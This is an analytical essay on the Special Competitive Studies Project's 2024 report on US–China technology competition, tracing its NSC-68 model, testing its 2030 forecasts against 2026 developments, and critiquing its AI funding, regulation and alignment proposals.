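# SCSP's "Vision for Competitiveness" (2024): a roadmap for US technology leadership to 2030

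## Who wrote the report, and the Cold War paper it imitates

*Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), subtitled "Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory", is a strategy paper of about eighty pages on the technology contest between the United States and China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a bipartisan non-profit in Washington, wrote it for national policymakers in a presidential election year and asked both parties to act on it. Its central claim is that the years from 2025 to 2030 will decide the contest. SCSP argues that the United States and its allies must mobilise behind a handful of technologies to win, with artificial intelligence (AI) at the centre.

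The report's cover gives only "May 2024" as the date, and the press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), does not give a day. The report most likely came out in the second half of the month, because a footnote cites the AI roadmap that a bipartisan group of senators released on 15 May, and reporters were questioning SCSP about the finished text by 3 June. The Defense Writers Group published that session as *The Honorable Mac Thornberry, Ylli Bajraktari, Special Competitive Studies Project* (2024).

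### From a federal commission to a private project

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body that worked from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Ylli Bajraktari was its executive director. At a June 2024 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) panel, *A Strategy for U.S. Competitiveness in Innovation*, Bajraktari credited the commission with 55 pieces of legislation and argued that technology competition with China was the one subject on which Congress still agreed.

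When the commission ended, the two men continued its work outside government by founding SCSP in October 2021, with Schmidt as chair and Bajraktari as president. SCSP's *What We Do* page describes the organization as an expansion of the commission, covering technologies beyond AI and concerns beyond national security. The page does not name SCSP's funders.

SCSP takes its name and method from the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger directed. In 1956 that project brought together people from both parties to define the country's main Cold War problems and build a consensus on them. According to a friendly profile in AI Today (2025), Kissinger suggested to Schmidt that they revive the model for AI and the threat from China, and Schmidt moved his commission team to the new project. The 2024 report opens with a page in Kissinger's memory.

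Bajraktari was born in Kosovo and saw NATO intervene there in 1999. In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored page on the *Foreign Affairs* website, he calls the intervention his first encounter with "U.S. power used for good" and his reason for joining the Department of Defense. Schmidt, who also invests in technology companies, supplied the report's main concept, "innovation power", which means a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technology quickly.

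Four others sit with them on the board of advisors, all with careers in defence policy:

- Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense
- Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy
- William "Mac" Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee
- Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration

Schadlow led the drafting of the 2017 National Security Strategy, which made great-power competition the organising idea of American policy. "Vision for Competitiveness" dates the country's "present course" from 2017, so at least one of its advisors helped set the course that SCSP now finds inadequate.

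### The warning of 2022

In September 2022, SCSP published its first large report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, which warned that the United States could lose the technology competition. Schadlow ranked China as America's most serious rival in ideology, economics, technology and military power alike. The report centred on three battlegrounds: microelectronics, 5G mobile networks and AI. SCSP wanted to bring the subject to Congress and the administration in time to improve the American position by 2025.

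In *A Competitiveness Agenda*, a chapter of the 2022 report, SCSP wrote that the United States had no hub for technology competition. It said the country needed to coordinate government and business, give decision-makers original analysis and carry out plans, though one office did not have to do all three. The 2024 report repeats the complaint and proposes a White House council, an office for analysis and a chartered non-profit to convene outsiders.

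The list of battlegrounds also grew from three to six between the two reports, with the addition of biotechnology, energy and advanced manufacturing. SCSP had described what defeat would look like in 2022, but in 2024 it set out to describe victory, and Bajraktari presented "strategic confidence" as the message. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, two months after the first report, and SCSP saw it as the visible start of an age of AI in which American firms led. The second report also widened the focus from China to a group of four hostile states with China at its head.

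### NSC-68 and what SCSP took from it

The report is modeled on NSC-68, a top-secret paper that American officials wrote for the National Security Council in 1950. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly, and Mao Zedong had proclaimed the People's Republic of China that October. President Harry Truman asked for a review of strategy. Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, led the work, and the paper circulated on 14 April 1950.

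Nitze's group described a world split between two irreconcilable systems, one of them seeking domination. It called for a large military build-up and for containing the Soviet Union worldwide. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out. Kissinger declassified the paper 25 years after it was drafted, a link that SCSP points out in its tribute to him.

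SCSP says that it took its inspiration from the "purpose, clarity, and structure" of NSC-68. The debt in structure is close enough to set side by side:

| NSC-68 (1950) | *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) |
|---|---|
| A chapter on the fundamental purpose of the United States | A chapter with the same title, followed by an inventory of political, economic, military and innovation strengths |
| A chapter on the fundamental design of the Kremlin | An annex on the "fundamental designs" of Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang |
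| Four courses of action: current policies, isolation, war, or a rapid build-up of the free world's strength | Three courses: the present course, isolation, or mobilisation of the free world's strength |
| Military build-up and global containment | Rebuilt deterrence, with future technology as "a new offset", meaning an edge that makes up for an enemy's other advantages |

SCSP dropped one of the four original courses, war. Nitze's group had raised the idea of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in order to reject it. The other three courses appear in the same order and have the same effect on the reader. The first two lead to decline, which leaves mobilisation as the only option. None of SCSP's courses centres on negotiated limits with China.

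The report's largest addition to its Cold War model is innovation. SCSP grants that military, diplomatic, economic and soft power won past contests, but it expects rivals to challenge all four and looks to innovation power for the decisive edge. This is why the report, though structured like a defence paper, spends so many pages on research funding and factories.

### The Axis of Disruptors

SCSP names four adversaries, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, where Nitze's group had one. It calls them the "Axis of Disruptors", a tacit coalition that wants to end the US-led international order. The best evidence for the coalition is the war in Ukraine, which Russia sustains with material support from the other three. SCSP also cites joint military exercises, transfers of drones, missiles and semiconductors, help evading sanctions, and diplomatic cover in international organisations. At the CFR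 panel, Bajraktari said the four had drawn much closer since the 2022 report.

SCSP describes the alignment as less an ideological bloc than "a marriage of convenience", and it accepts that mutual distrust keeps the four out of formal alliances and that their actions may not yet be coordinated. Elsewhere it calls them "like-minded and similarly governed", which is hard to reconcile with its own annex, where the four regimes are a communist party, a personal autocracy, a clerical establishment and a hereditary dynasty.

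There is good evidence that China, Iran and North Korea have helped Russia fight, but less evidence that the four share a strategy. Grouping them makes the danger look larger, but in technology, the report's subject, the threat is largely from China, the only serious opponent in the race for the six technologies. SCSP itself writes that Russia has struggled at the leading edge of science since the Soviet collapse and now relies on Beijing for modern systems, and it credits Iran and North Korea mainly with progress in weapons, space and cyber operations.

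### Where the analogy strains

SCSP concedes that China is "much more integrated into the global economy" than the closed-off Soviet Union of the 1950s, and that China's system adapts faster to changes in technology. This is the most important difference between 1950 and 2024, but it appears in a passage on research policy, far from the pages on NSC-68.

Containing the Soviet Union cost the United States little commercially because Americans did little business there. Containing China costs both sides money. SCSP acknowledges this, warning that the United States could face higher prices and lower growth if it keeps displacing Chinese inputs without deeper economic ties to its allies. Economic integration also gives Beijing a tool that Moscow never had on the same scale. SCSP says the Chinese Communist Party uses the promise of access to its market to silence critics and bring governments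 and companies into line. The report proposes more trade with friendly countries, which may well be right, but NSC-68 offers little guidance on how to contain one of America's main suppliers.

Ownership of the technology has also changed. In 1950 the American government owned the bomb and the laboratories that built it. Bajraktari told CFR that private companies now develop AI and that the government has nothing equivalent in its own labs. He raised this as an obstacle to talks with China, since it is unclear who would speak for the companies. It is equally an obstacle to mobilisation, because Washington has to persuade or pay firms that it could once have directed.

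NSC-68 followed the shock of the Soviet atomic bomb, and even so Truman adopted its conclusions only in September 1950, after North Korea had invaded the South. SCSP wrote when the United States was in a strong position. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who moderated the CFR panel, asked why a country ahead in AI models, chips and research needed a new NSC-68. Bajraktari replied that China had moved ahead in solar power, 5G and digital infrastructure while Washington was not paying attention. Those losses are real and support a case for vigilance, but without an event comparable to the Soviet bomb, it is harder to say whether they support mobilisation on the scale of the early Cold War.

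Thompson, who is also Nitze's grandson, put the oldest criticism of NSC-68 to the panel, which is that it helped create the Cold War it described when another relationship with Moscow may still have been possible. He asked whether a new version could do the same with China. Bajraktari replied that American measures were a correction. He said China had set out its ambitions years earlier, in industrial plans such as Made in China 2025 and in its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and had funded them.

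That reply deals with who moved first but not with escalation, since a state with ambitious plans of its own can still harden them when a rival mobilises. The report gives this risk little weight. In its introduction, SCSP calls the "constant red-teaming of risks of escalation", or testing each move for how an adversary might react, "counterproductive". Thompson pointed out that his grandfather, after writing NSC-68, spent the rest of his career negotiating arms agreements with the Russians. Bajraktari was sceptical of an equivalent with China. He accused Beijing of breaking earlier promises on hacking and intellectual property, and said he saw no point in talks without clear objectives. Zoë Baird, until that month a senior counsellor at the Commerce Department, thought Washington should use every tool it had, including such talks, which she believed had helped to avoid unnecessary conflict.

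### Three pillars

The programme has three pillars. SCSP named the first, "Reimagine the Endless Frontier", after *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which the engineer Vannevar Bush argued for permanent federal funding of research. This pillar covers national programmes, or "moonshots", in the six technologies, along with research money, new institutions and the regulation of AI. In its press release, SCSP lists artificial general intelligence (AI with general ability across virtually all tasks) as the first of the six, but in the report it more often refers simply to AI. SCSP also cites a 2023 article from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that draws on Bush to argue for scientific self-reliance.

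The second pillar, on peace and security, applies the technologies to diplomacy, the armed forces, intelligence and alliances. The third, on economic advantage, covers domestic production capacity, trade and economic statecraft with allies, and the competition for skilled workers.

SCSP begins its case in the introduction by saying that the international situation demands "a grand strategy", but a page later it states that the document, despite its breadth, is not an all-encompassing one. SCSP calls it "a technology-first vision" for mastering the next wave of innovation with allies and prevailing over China and the rest of the axis. SCSP says the document leaves out the overarching national objectives and the means of directing every instrument of power towards them. NSC-68 had promised both in its official title, "United States Objectives and Programs for National Security".

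## The US–China trajectory projected to 2030, and the record so far

SCSP writes that success between 2025 and 2030 "is critical". It compares three policies Washington could follow and describes where each would lead, without giving year-by-year forecasts or probabilities. The projection therefore depends on how fair that comparison is, on a few statistics about where the two countries stood in 2024, and on a set of predictions about technology. Nearly two years of the period have passed, so some of the predictions can now be checked.

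The introduction does not explain why the window closes in 2030. The date matches Beijing's target for leading the world in AI. Lin (2026) observed in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that this target comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. SCSP warns of challenges that could "irreversibly shape the future", but it does not identify anything that would become irreversible after 2030.

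### Defeat and victory

*What Does Winning Look Like?*, the chapter that sets up the comparison, restates SCSP's 2022 description of a US defeat. In this scenario, China dominates the economy of the future and captures trillions of dollars from the next wave of technologies. Its technology spreads across the globe, and authoritarian government spreads with it. The internet splits, every country's digital infrastructure is compromised, the American military loses its technological edge, and the United States can no longer count on a supply of chips.

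"Vision for Competitiveness" (2024) describes victory as a world in which democracies are the most prosperous societies and new industries start there. In that world, their supply chains have no weak points, and their technology offsets their adversaries' military spending and deters attacks. The internet stays open, with disinformation confined to its "dark corners".

Neither picture includes a threshold, so two readers could look at the same world in 2031 and disagree about who had won. Parts of SCSP's picture of victory also look out of reach by then. SCSP cites an estimate it commissioned from Fathom Consulting that the United States and its allies import $1 trillion of strategically critical goods a year from China and states in its orbit, out of $5 trillion in all. Replacing even half of that $1 trillion within six years would be a huge undertaking, and the picture of victory has no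 supply-chain vulnerabilities left.

### The three courses of action

SCSP examines the first two courses under four headings and predicts the following:

| Course | Political | Economic | Military | Technological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | Stronger alliances, but weak deterrence; more Chinese pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines | Fewer Chinese inputs without closer trade with allies; higher prices, lower growth | Forces too thin for a war in several regions at once | A lead in AI, alongside losses in 5G, car batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones |
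| Disengage | Russia tests NATO; Japan and South Korea consider their own deterrents | Trade retaliation, slower growth, less say over global rules | Fewer allies, stronger enemies, perhaps a costly return | Less foreign capital and talent; rivals pull ahead |
| Mobilise the free world | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment |

SCSP credits the present course, which it dates from 2017, with substantial progress. Two administrations strengthened US alliances, screened Chinese investment and funded semiconductors and clean energy. But SCSP objects that none of this stopped Russia from invading Ukraine or Iran from attacking Israel directly. It warns that if the present course continues, the four adversaries could draw closer and coordinate their disruptions, while repeated failures could strengthen isolationism at home and gradually lead to US withdrawal.

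SCSP is more critical of withdrawal, calling a free Taiwan without American support "nearly inconceivable". It also notes that imports equaled 14% of American GDP in 2022 and that many would be hard to replace. If the United States withdrew, SCSP expects that it would eventually either accept an order dictated by its adversaries or rearm at great expense with fewer allies.

SCSP does not examine mobilisation in the same way. It drops the four headings and describes what each pillar of its programme would achieve. It concedes that the country is in "a fiscally and politically constrained environment", but it does not estimate the cost of mobilisation or discuss how Beijing might respond or what would happen if it failed. One proposal alone, raising federal research spending from 0.73% of GDP to 1%, would cost about $74 billion a year, based on 2023 GDP.

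Mobilising could also make AI less safe. At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the steps needed to make AI safe (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). A fair comparison would have included this risk. SCSP instead asks that discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) not "predominantly focus on the risks".

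The comparison makes a reasonable case against isolation but is much weaker on the choice between continuing and mobilising, because those two options overlap. Both include alliances, industrial policy, research funding and limits on Chinese access to technology, and SCSP mostly wants more of each. Without the costs of both options, the comparison cannot establish how much more is justified.

### The starting position in 2024

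Three sets of figures support SCSP's account of where the two countries stood.

The first is economic size. Using International Monetary Fund data, SCSP puts 2023 GDP at $27.36 trillion for the United States and $17.66 trillion for China. It calls the American economy "more than a third larger", which understates the American lead, since those figures make it 55% larger. SCSP may have reversed the comparison, because China's economy was about 35% smaller than America's.

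On industry, SCSP relies on the Hamilton Index, a measure of output in advanced sectors compiled by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. China's share of world output in these sectors rose from 3% in 1998 to 25% in 2020. This is SCSP's best evidence for a long-term shift, but the data end before recent US subsidies for chips and clean energy could have had any effect.

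The talent figures come from MacroPolo, which tracked where the top 20% of AI researchers work. Between 2019 and 2022, China's share rose from 11% to 28% and the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Two data points three years apart are weak evidence of a trend, but later evidence supports it. In *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, Rogelberg (2026) reported, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that the number of technology experts moving to the United States was falling to a very low level.

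### How the technology forecasts have fared

SCSP correctly predicted the rise of agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals, remember more, use tools and carry out plans. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

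The 2024 report gives no date for AGI. Eight months later, SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027", citing an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. One year of that range remains. SCSP regards the definition of AGI as unsettled, so people may well disagree about whether the forecast came true.

**Open models.** SCSP predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would keep lagging behind the best proprietary ones because they would be expensive and difficult to scale up. The best open-weight models do still lag, but the gap is small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then its weights. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one.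 Moonshot claims the model is comparable to the best American ones.

SCSP's larger mistake was about who would benefit from open-source technology. In 2024 it described this technology as "a competitive advantage of the U.S. innovation ecosystem" and worried that overregulation would waste it. By January 2025 it was describing Alibaba's Qwen as one of the most downloaded model families on Hugging Face, the main online library of open models. American companies now build on Chinese models too. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service. Open models are cheap to run and easy to customise, and work like customer service may not require the best model available.

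SCSP wrote that most users would have to choose between someone else's powerful closed model and a weaker open model that gave them more freedom, but it did not expect the open models they chose to be Chinese so often.

SCSP wrote that only a very small number of countries and companies had the resources to build frontier systems. It was right about countries; JPMorganChase describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race". It was less right about companies, since Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier developers and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Most of the Chinese developers are not at the frontier, but their number makes China's position less dependent on any one company.

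**Computing and energy.** SCSP warned that AI's demand for computing and electricity was growing faster than chips were improving, creating a bottleneck that "threatens AI progress". Both shortages are real, but they have affected the two countries differently. At the Harvard forum, Sullivan credited the American lead largely to advanced chips, The Harvard Crimson reported. He said China makes about 4% as many as Nvidia, the leading American designer, though smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

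Electricity is the American weak point. In January 2025 SCSP cited a projection that data centres could use up to 8% of the country's electricity by 2030, and it doubted that utilities could expand supply fast enough. JPMorganChase counts "vast energy infrastructure" among China's advantages. SCSP presented this constraint mainly as a technical limit on AI in general, but for strategy it matters more that the United States may run short of power while China is short of chips.

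**China's economy.** In 2024 China had a property crisis, a shrinking population and high youth unemployment. SCSP thought the slowdown had delayed China's rise to largest economy "possibly in perpetuity", but predicted that economic weakness would not end China's technological challenge, which is perhaps its best prediction. Private investment in AI in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023. The Next Web (2026) reported that the ratio had reached 23 in the 2026 edition of the Stanford index, yet the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed sharply. Private investment leaves out state money, so the true difference in spending is smaller. Even so, China has kept up with far less private capital than SCSP's emphasis on funding would suggest.

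### How large is the American lead?

Estimates from 2026 put the United States ahead, but they use different measures. The Stanford index compares scores on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. Arena's scale works like a chess rating, so a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. MeriTalk reports the lead as 2.7%, which is not very helpful on this kind of scale.

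*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These percentages should not be read as one series, because a change of benchmark can move the number as much as a change in the models.

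Time is a better unit for SCSP's purposes because it shows how long the United States might have a capability to itself. Sullivan estimated the lead at "somewhere in the order of six months or so". The Harvard Crimson reported that Bajraktari, speaking beside him, agreed that the United States was ahead on frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The gap may widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Chinese labs face pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

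A lead of six to nine months is valuable, but it is short compared with a six-year contest. It would also need constant renewal, which makes it a weak basis for the enduring advantage SCSP wants by 2030.

SCSP's later assessments are more cautious than its 2024 report. *Welcome to the Arena*, published in January 2025, updates SCSP's 2022 "gaps analysis", which compared the two countries across twelve technologies. Its key findings put the United States ahead in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, and China ahead in batteries and 5G. Yet the AI chapter rates the field as "Contested", with moderate confidence, and gives its future direction the same rating. The chapter's assessment is hard to reconcile with the key findings, and it looks closer to what happened over the next two years. China's lead in batteries was clear, with capacity to produce 1,705 gigawatt-hours a year in 2023,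 compared with 93 in the United States.

SCSP has since replaced the gaps analysis with a Tech Scorecard, which rates each country from 1 to 5 on measures in five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government leverage. SCSP declines to combine the categories into a single score because that would require assumptions about how much each one matters. SCSP's *Project Overview* describes policymakers as working in a "fog of conflicting metrics".

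### One race or several

The United States and China may not be in the same AI race. Kyle Chan said in written testimony for a House select committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

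On this view, China is also competing to deploy AI cheaply and widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models lower the cost of AI in factories, logistics networks and robotics, strengthening industries in which China already leads. The Stanford index also shows China ahead in industrial robot installations, patents and publications. The United States could therefore keep its six-month lead in models and still lose ground in the industries that use them. A mobilisation aimed mainly at AGI would focus on models, where the United States is already strongest.

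SCSP has a good reply to this. It wrote in 2024 that "AGI alone will be insufficient" and that leadership would go to the countries that mastered all six battleground technologies together. It said the spread of technology through the economy was the key driver of long-term productivity growth, and a third of its programme concerns factories, trade and skilled workers. At Harvard, Bajraktari said China's method, as seen in 5G, drones and solar panels, was to acquire a technology, scale it up at home and sell it abroad at very low prices. He plainly thinks China is competing for markets.

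SCSP can also point to Beijing's ambitions. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the 2026 US threat assessment describes a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. SCSP also wants the United States to have influence over the world's AI, though China may be taking a different route to it.

The reply makes victory harder to define. With six technologies and now five categories for each, the most likely result in 2030 is that each country leads in some and trails in others, much as in 2024. SCSP's three courses of action provide no way to decide whether that would count as winning.

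## What the report recommends on artificial intelligence

SCSP wants the US government to accelerate the development of AGI. It puts this first among its technology programmes, ahead of biotechnology and computing, but at the outset it asks only for a task force to write a strategy.

### The AGI task force

In SCSP's *Reimagine the Endless Frontier*, the chapter on the first pillar, the task force consists of technologists and leaders from Congress, the executive branch, industry, civil society and universities. It would have four jobs:

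1. Assess the path to AGI, including the country's technological standing, its adversaries' capabilities and the bottlenecks in hardware, data and software.
2. Prepare the country for the effects of AGI on work, education, society and geopolitics.
3. Propose policies for developing and deploying AGI that respect American law and democratic values and guard against misuse.
4. Set up a working group with close allies for joint research and common standards.

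Part of the task force's remit comes from *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They wanted a commission to keep the country competitive in AI and to study AI's cultural effects, and SCSP gives the task force both goals.

A strategy process makes sense for a technology that does not yet exist and has no agreed definition. But SCSP does not specify who would appoint the task force, when it would report or how much it could spend. Schmidt's federal commission took about three years. A task force that began in 2025 and took as long would finish in 2028, after more than half of SCSP's decisive period had passed.

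### The moonshots

In its press release, SCSP counts AGI among six national moonshots. In the report, only the other five fields have a programme with something to build:

- Biotechnology: "Medshield", a standing national system to detect new pathogens and speed up vaccines and treatments
- Advanced networks: free-space optical networks, which carry data by laser without cables
- Computing: hybrid systems that combine conventional chips with new kinds of hardware
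- Energy: several fusion pilot plants supplying the grid within a decade
- Advanced manufacturing: 500 "Factories on the Frontier", where software controls production

SCSP writes that every moonshot needs resources and a "National Mission Manager" who is accountable for its success. However, it assigns a manager to only one of its six moonshots, hybrid computing, and gives no budget for any of them. It refers readers to separate action plans for biotechnology, networks, computing and energy, and promised another on manufacturing for the summer of 2024, but it cites none for AGI.

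The factory target also changes. *Catalyze Enduring Economic Advantage in the AI Era*, SCSP's chapter on the third pillar, suggests a national goal of 1,000 "software-defined, intelligent factories" rather than 500. The 500 could be a more advanced subset of the 1,000, but the descriptions are very similar and SCSP does not connect them. SCSP wants the government to support the factories with tax incentives, so a budget official would need to know which number it meant.

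### The money

SCSP's goal of spending 1% of GDP on federal research by 2030 would raise annual funding from about $200 billion to $274 billion, based on 2023 GDP. The starting figure is consistent with PCAST (2024), the president's council of science advisers, which put federal research funding at $200 billion in fiscal year 2023 and found that it stalled at about that level in 2024.

The cost in 2030 would be higher because the target is a share of a growing economy. If GDP grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, 1% of GDP will be about $360 billion in 2030, roughly 80% more than the government spent in 2023.

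SCSP also wants federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026. The federal AI commission proposed that figure in 2021 as roughly comparable to federal spending on biomedical research, and SCSP (2024) explained it in a January paper on research funding. Most of the money would go through civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

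The plan was already far behind schedule when SCSP repeated it in May 2024. SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported a congressional figure of $2.1 billion for 2023. The table compares the path to $32 billion with annual doubling from that actual level.

| Fiscal year | Path that reaches $32 billion | Doubling from actual 2023 spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $2.1 billion |
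| 2024 | $8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $16.8 billion |

The report came out more than halfway through fiscal year 2024, so Congress would have had to almost quadruple the previous year's spending within a few months to get back on the path. In September, SCSP (2024) acknowledged that spending fell "far short" of the commission's target. In 2025, the government spent roughly $3.3 billion (CSIS, *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*), about a fifth of the $16 billion the path required.

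SCSP justifies public funding better than its timetable. Private investors often want returns sooner than basic research or a first-of-a-kind factory can provide. SCSP therefore wants the government to be the first buyer of some new technologies and to set up a public-private fund for others. It also supports the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

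American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, according to CSIS, so even $32 billion of federal money would have to go where companies spend too little. The testing and evaluation of frontier models is a good example, which SCSP gave in its January paper but did not make a spending priority in the May report.

Federal AI spending has since grown in a different direction. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (Desouza, 2026) found that spending on AI contracts was rising sharply and remained focused on the Defense Department. The president's 2026 budget proposed cutting overall research funding by 22%, according to CSIS's *Cuts to Federal R&D Funding Undermine U.S. National Security*.

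### New institutions

SCSP again proposes the three bodies from its 2022 work to coordinate all this: a Technology Competitiveness Council to run national technology strategy, an Office for Global Competition Analysis to compare the United States with its rivals from one administration to the next, and a United States Advanced Technology Forum for outside experts.

The analysis office is easy to justify because governments need a consistent view of who leads in which technology, and the competing estimates of the American lead in AI show how hard that is to get. The council is harder to judge because SCSP also proposes a White House office for advanced manufacturing and a White House lead for economic security, each with a coordinating role. SCSP suggests about a dozen new bodies across its three pillars, but it does not explain how those in the White House would divide their work or whether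 the AGI task force would report to the council.

### Regulation and open models

SCSP wants agencies to focus on AI uses that are highly consequential for society, whether harmful or beneficial, rather than regulate every use, and to adapt the rules to each sector. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop methods for identifying risk and bias. SCSP worries that if officials focus only on reducing risk, they will neglect the benefits of a new technology.

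This approach suits AI with a defined purpose. A medical regulator, for instance, can judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe for patients. It suits AGI much less well, because such a general system does not belong to any one sector. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before anyone uses it that way, and it is unclear which agency would be responsible for checking for that danger. SCSP leaves rules for AGI to the task force.

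SCSP says that open models help start-ups and university researchers, but that a developer that releases a model's weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour) can no longer update, monitor or withdraw it. Others can remove the model's safeguards with further training, as researchers did to Meta's open model Llama 2 in an experiment that SCSP cites.

SCSP's recommendation is to "find ways to effectively govern" open models without harming American developers. It does not suggest any, such as testing models before release or setting a level of capability above which companies should keep the weights private. Eight months later, SCSP was still asking the government for "a simple position" on open models. The success of Chinese open models has made such a position harder to find, since American limits would not stop people from downloading them.

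### Defence, intelligence, trade, schools and visas

The second and third pillars apply AI to the rest of government and the economy. The table gives one proposal from each of five areas.

| Area | Proposal | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A Joint Futures Command to study how technology will change warfare, advise on the design of forces and buy selected new systems | Its budget and its authority over the services |
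| Intelligence | A single agency for open-source intelligence, replacing work now spread across the CIA and other agencies | Whether it should sit inside the intelligence community |
| Export controls | Controls covering whole sectors or countries, with a joint regime among allies | Which allies would join, and on what terms |
| Schools | Federal programmes and grants to help states bring AI into all public classrooms, from kindergarten to college | The cost |
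| Skilled immigration | More H-1B and O-1 visas, the main routes for skilled and exceptionally qualified workers, in critical technologies | The number of visas |

Good evidence supports the visa proposal. According to National Science Foundation figures that SCSP cites, more than half of the computer and mathematical scientists and engineers working in the United States in 2022 were born abroad. More visas would cost little compared with the research targets, but Congress would have to agree on immigration reform, which SCSP admits is difficult.

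Export controls on advanced chips target China's main weakness in AI. SCSP wants broader controls because US adversaries have found loopholes in the current ones. It also recommends giving the Commerce Department more enforcement capacity, including AI tools to search supply-chain data for violations. Broader controls would further reduce American and allied companies' sales, a loss SCSP does not estimate.

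### What SCSP does about risk

SCSP does not want risk to dominate discussion of AGI. Rival countries are trying to develop AGI first, and SCSP fears that Americans will lose sight of the need to compete.

SCSP discusses several dangers, including misuse of open models, easier production of biological weapons, cyberattacks on automated factories and AI-generated disinformation. Its most striking warning, in a footnote, is that the results of unstable interactions between AI agents from different developers "could be catastrophic". SCSP expected developers to prohibit any contact between their agents and those of other developers at first, through terms of service and licences. That is weak protection against a catastrophe, especially as SCSP also thought that well-designed interactions could be useful, which would give companies a reason to allow them.

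Most of the dangers SCSP lists come from people who misuse AI. It offers much less on AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers call the work of preventing this "alignment", but SCSP uses the word to mean that AGI should be consistent with democratic values and international norms. It proposes no programme of research on preventing unintended goals, even though it expects agentic AI and possibly models whose knowledge "exceeds all of humanity".

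SCSP objects only to risk dominating the discussion, and it asks the task force for policies to reduce risk. There are also reasons for its emphasis. SCSP argues that a country at the forefront of AI can shape the rules for everyone else. If China built AGI first, American safety rules might have little influence over it. The leading AI companies also do their own alignment research, so SCSP could reasonably have thought that public money was needed more elsewhere.

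However, leaving alignment to companies fits badly with SCSP's argument for federal research. In its January 2024 paper, SCSP wrote that private money should concentrate on commercial products, while federal money should support long-term work for the public good. Alignment research is a good candidate for federal money on those terms. A reliable way to control advanced AI would benefit every developer, including those that had not paid for it, so companies are likely to invest too little. Federal funding would not have to be expensive, since one per cent of the $32 billion target would be $320 million a year.

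If very powerful AGI could arrive soon, that is also a reason to do more about safety, because there is less time to learn how to control it and more harm if nobody can. Several participants in a January 2026 panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that expert forecasts for AGI had shortened, and thought this strengthened the case for early precautionary planning. SCSP could reasonably argue for more attention to the benefits of AGI, but this does not justify leaving alignment research out of a programme that aims to accelerate AGI.

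### Manhattan Projects and Schmidt's later views

After the 2024 election, SCSP became more ambitious about AGI. Its *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a January memo for the new president, proposes a six-month steering committee instead of the task force. The committee is modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose members drove the development of radar and the atomic bomb. It would report directly to the president and lead to several parallel "Manhattan-styled programs". One would be a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area. A general would run it, and the president's AI adviser would oversee the work.

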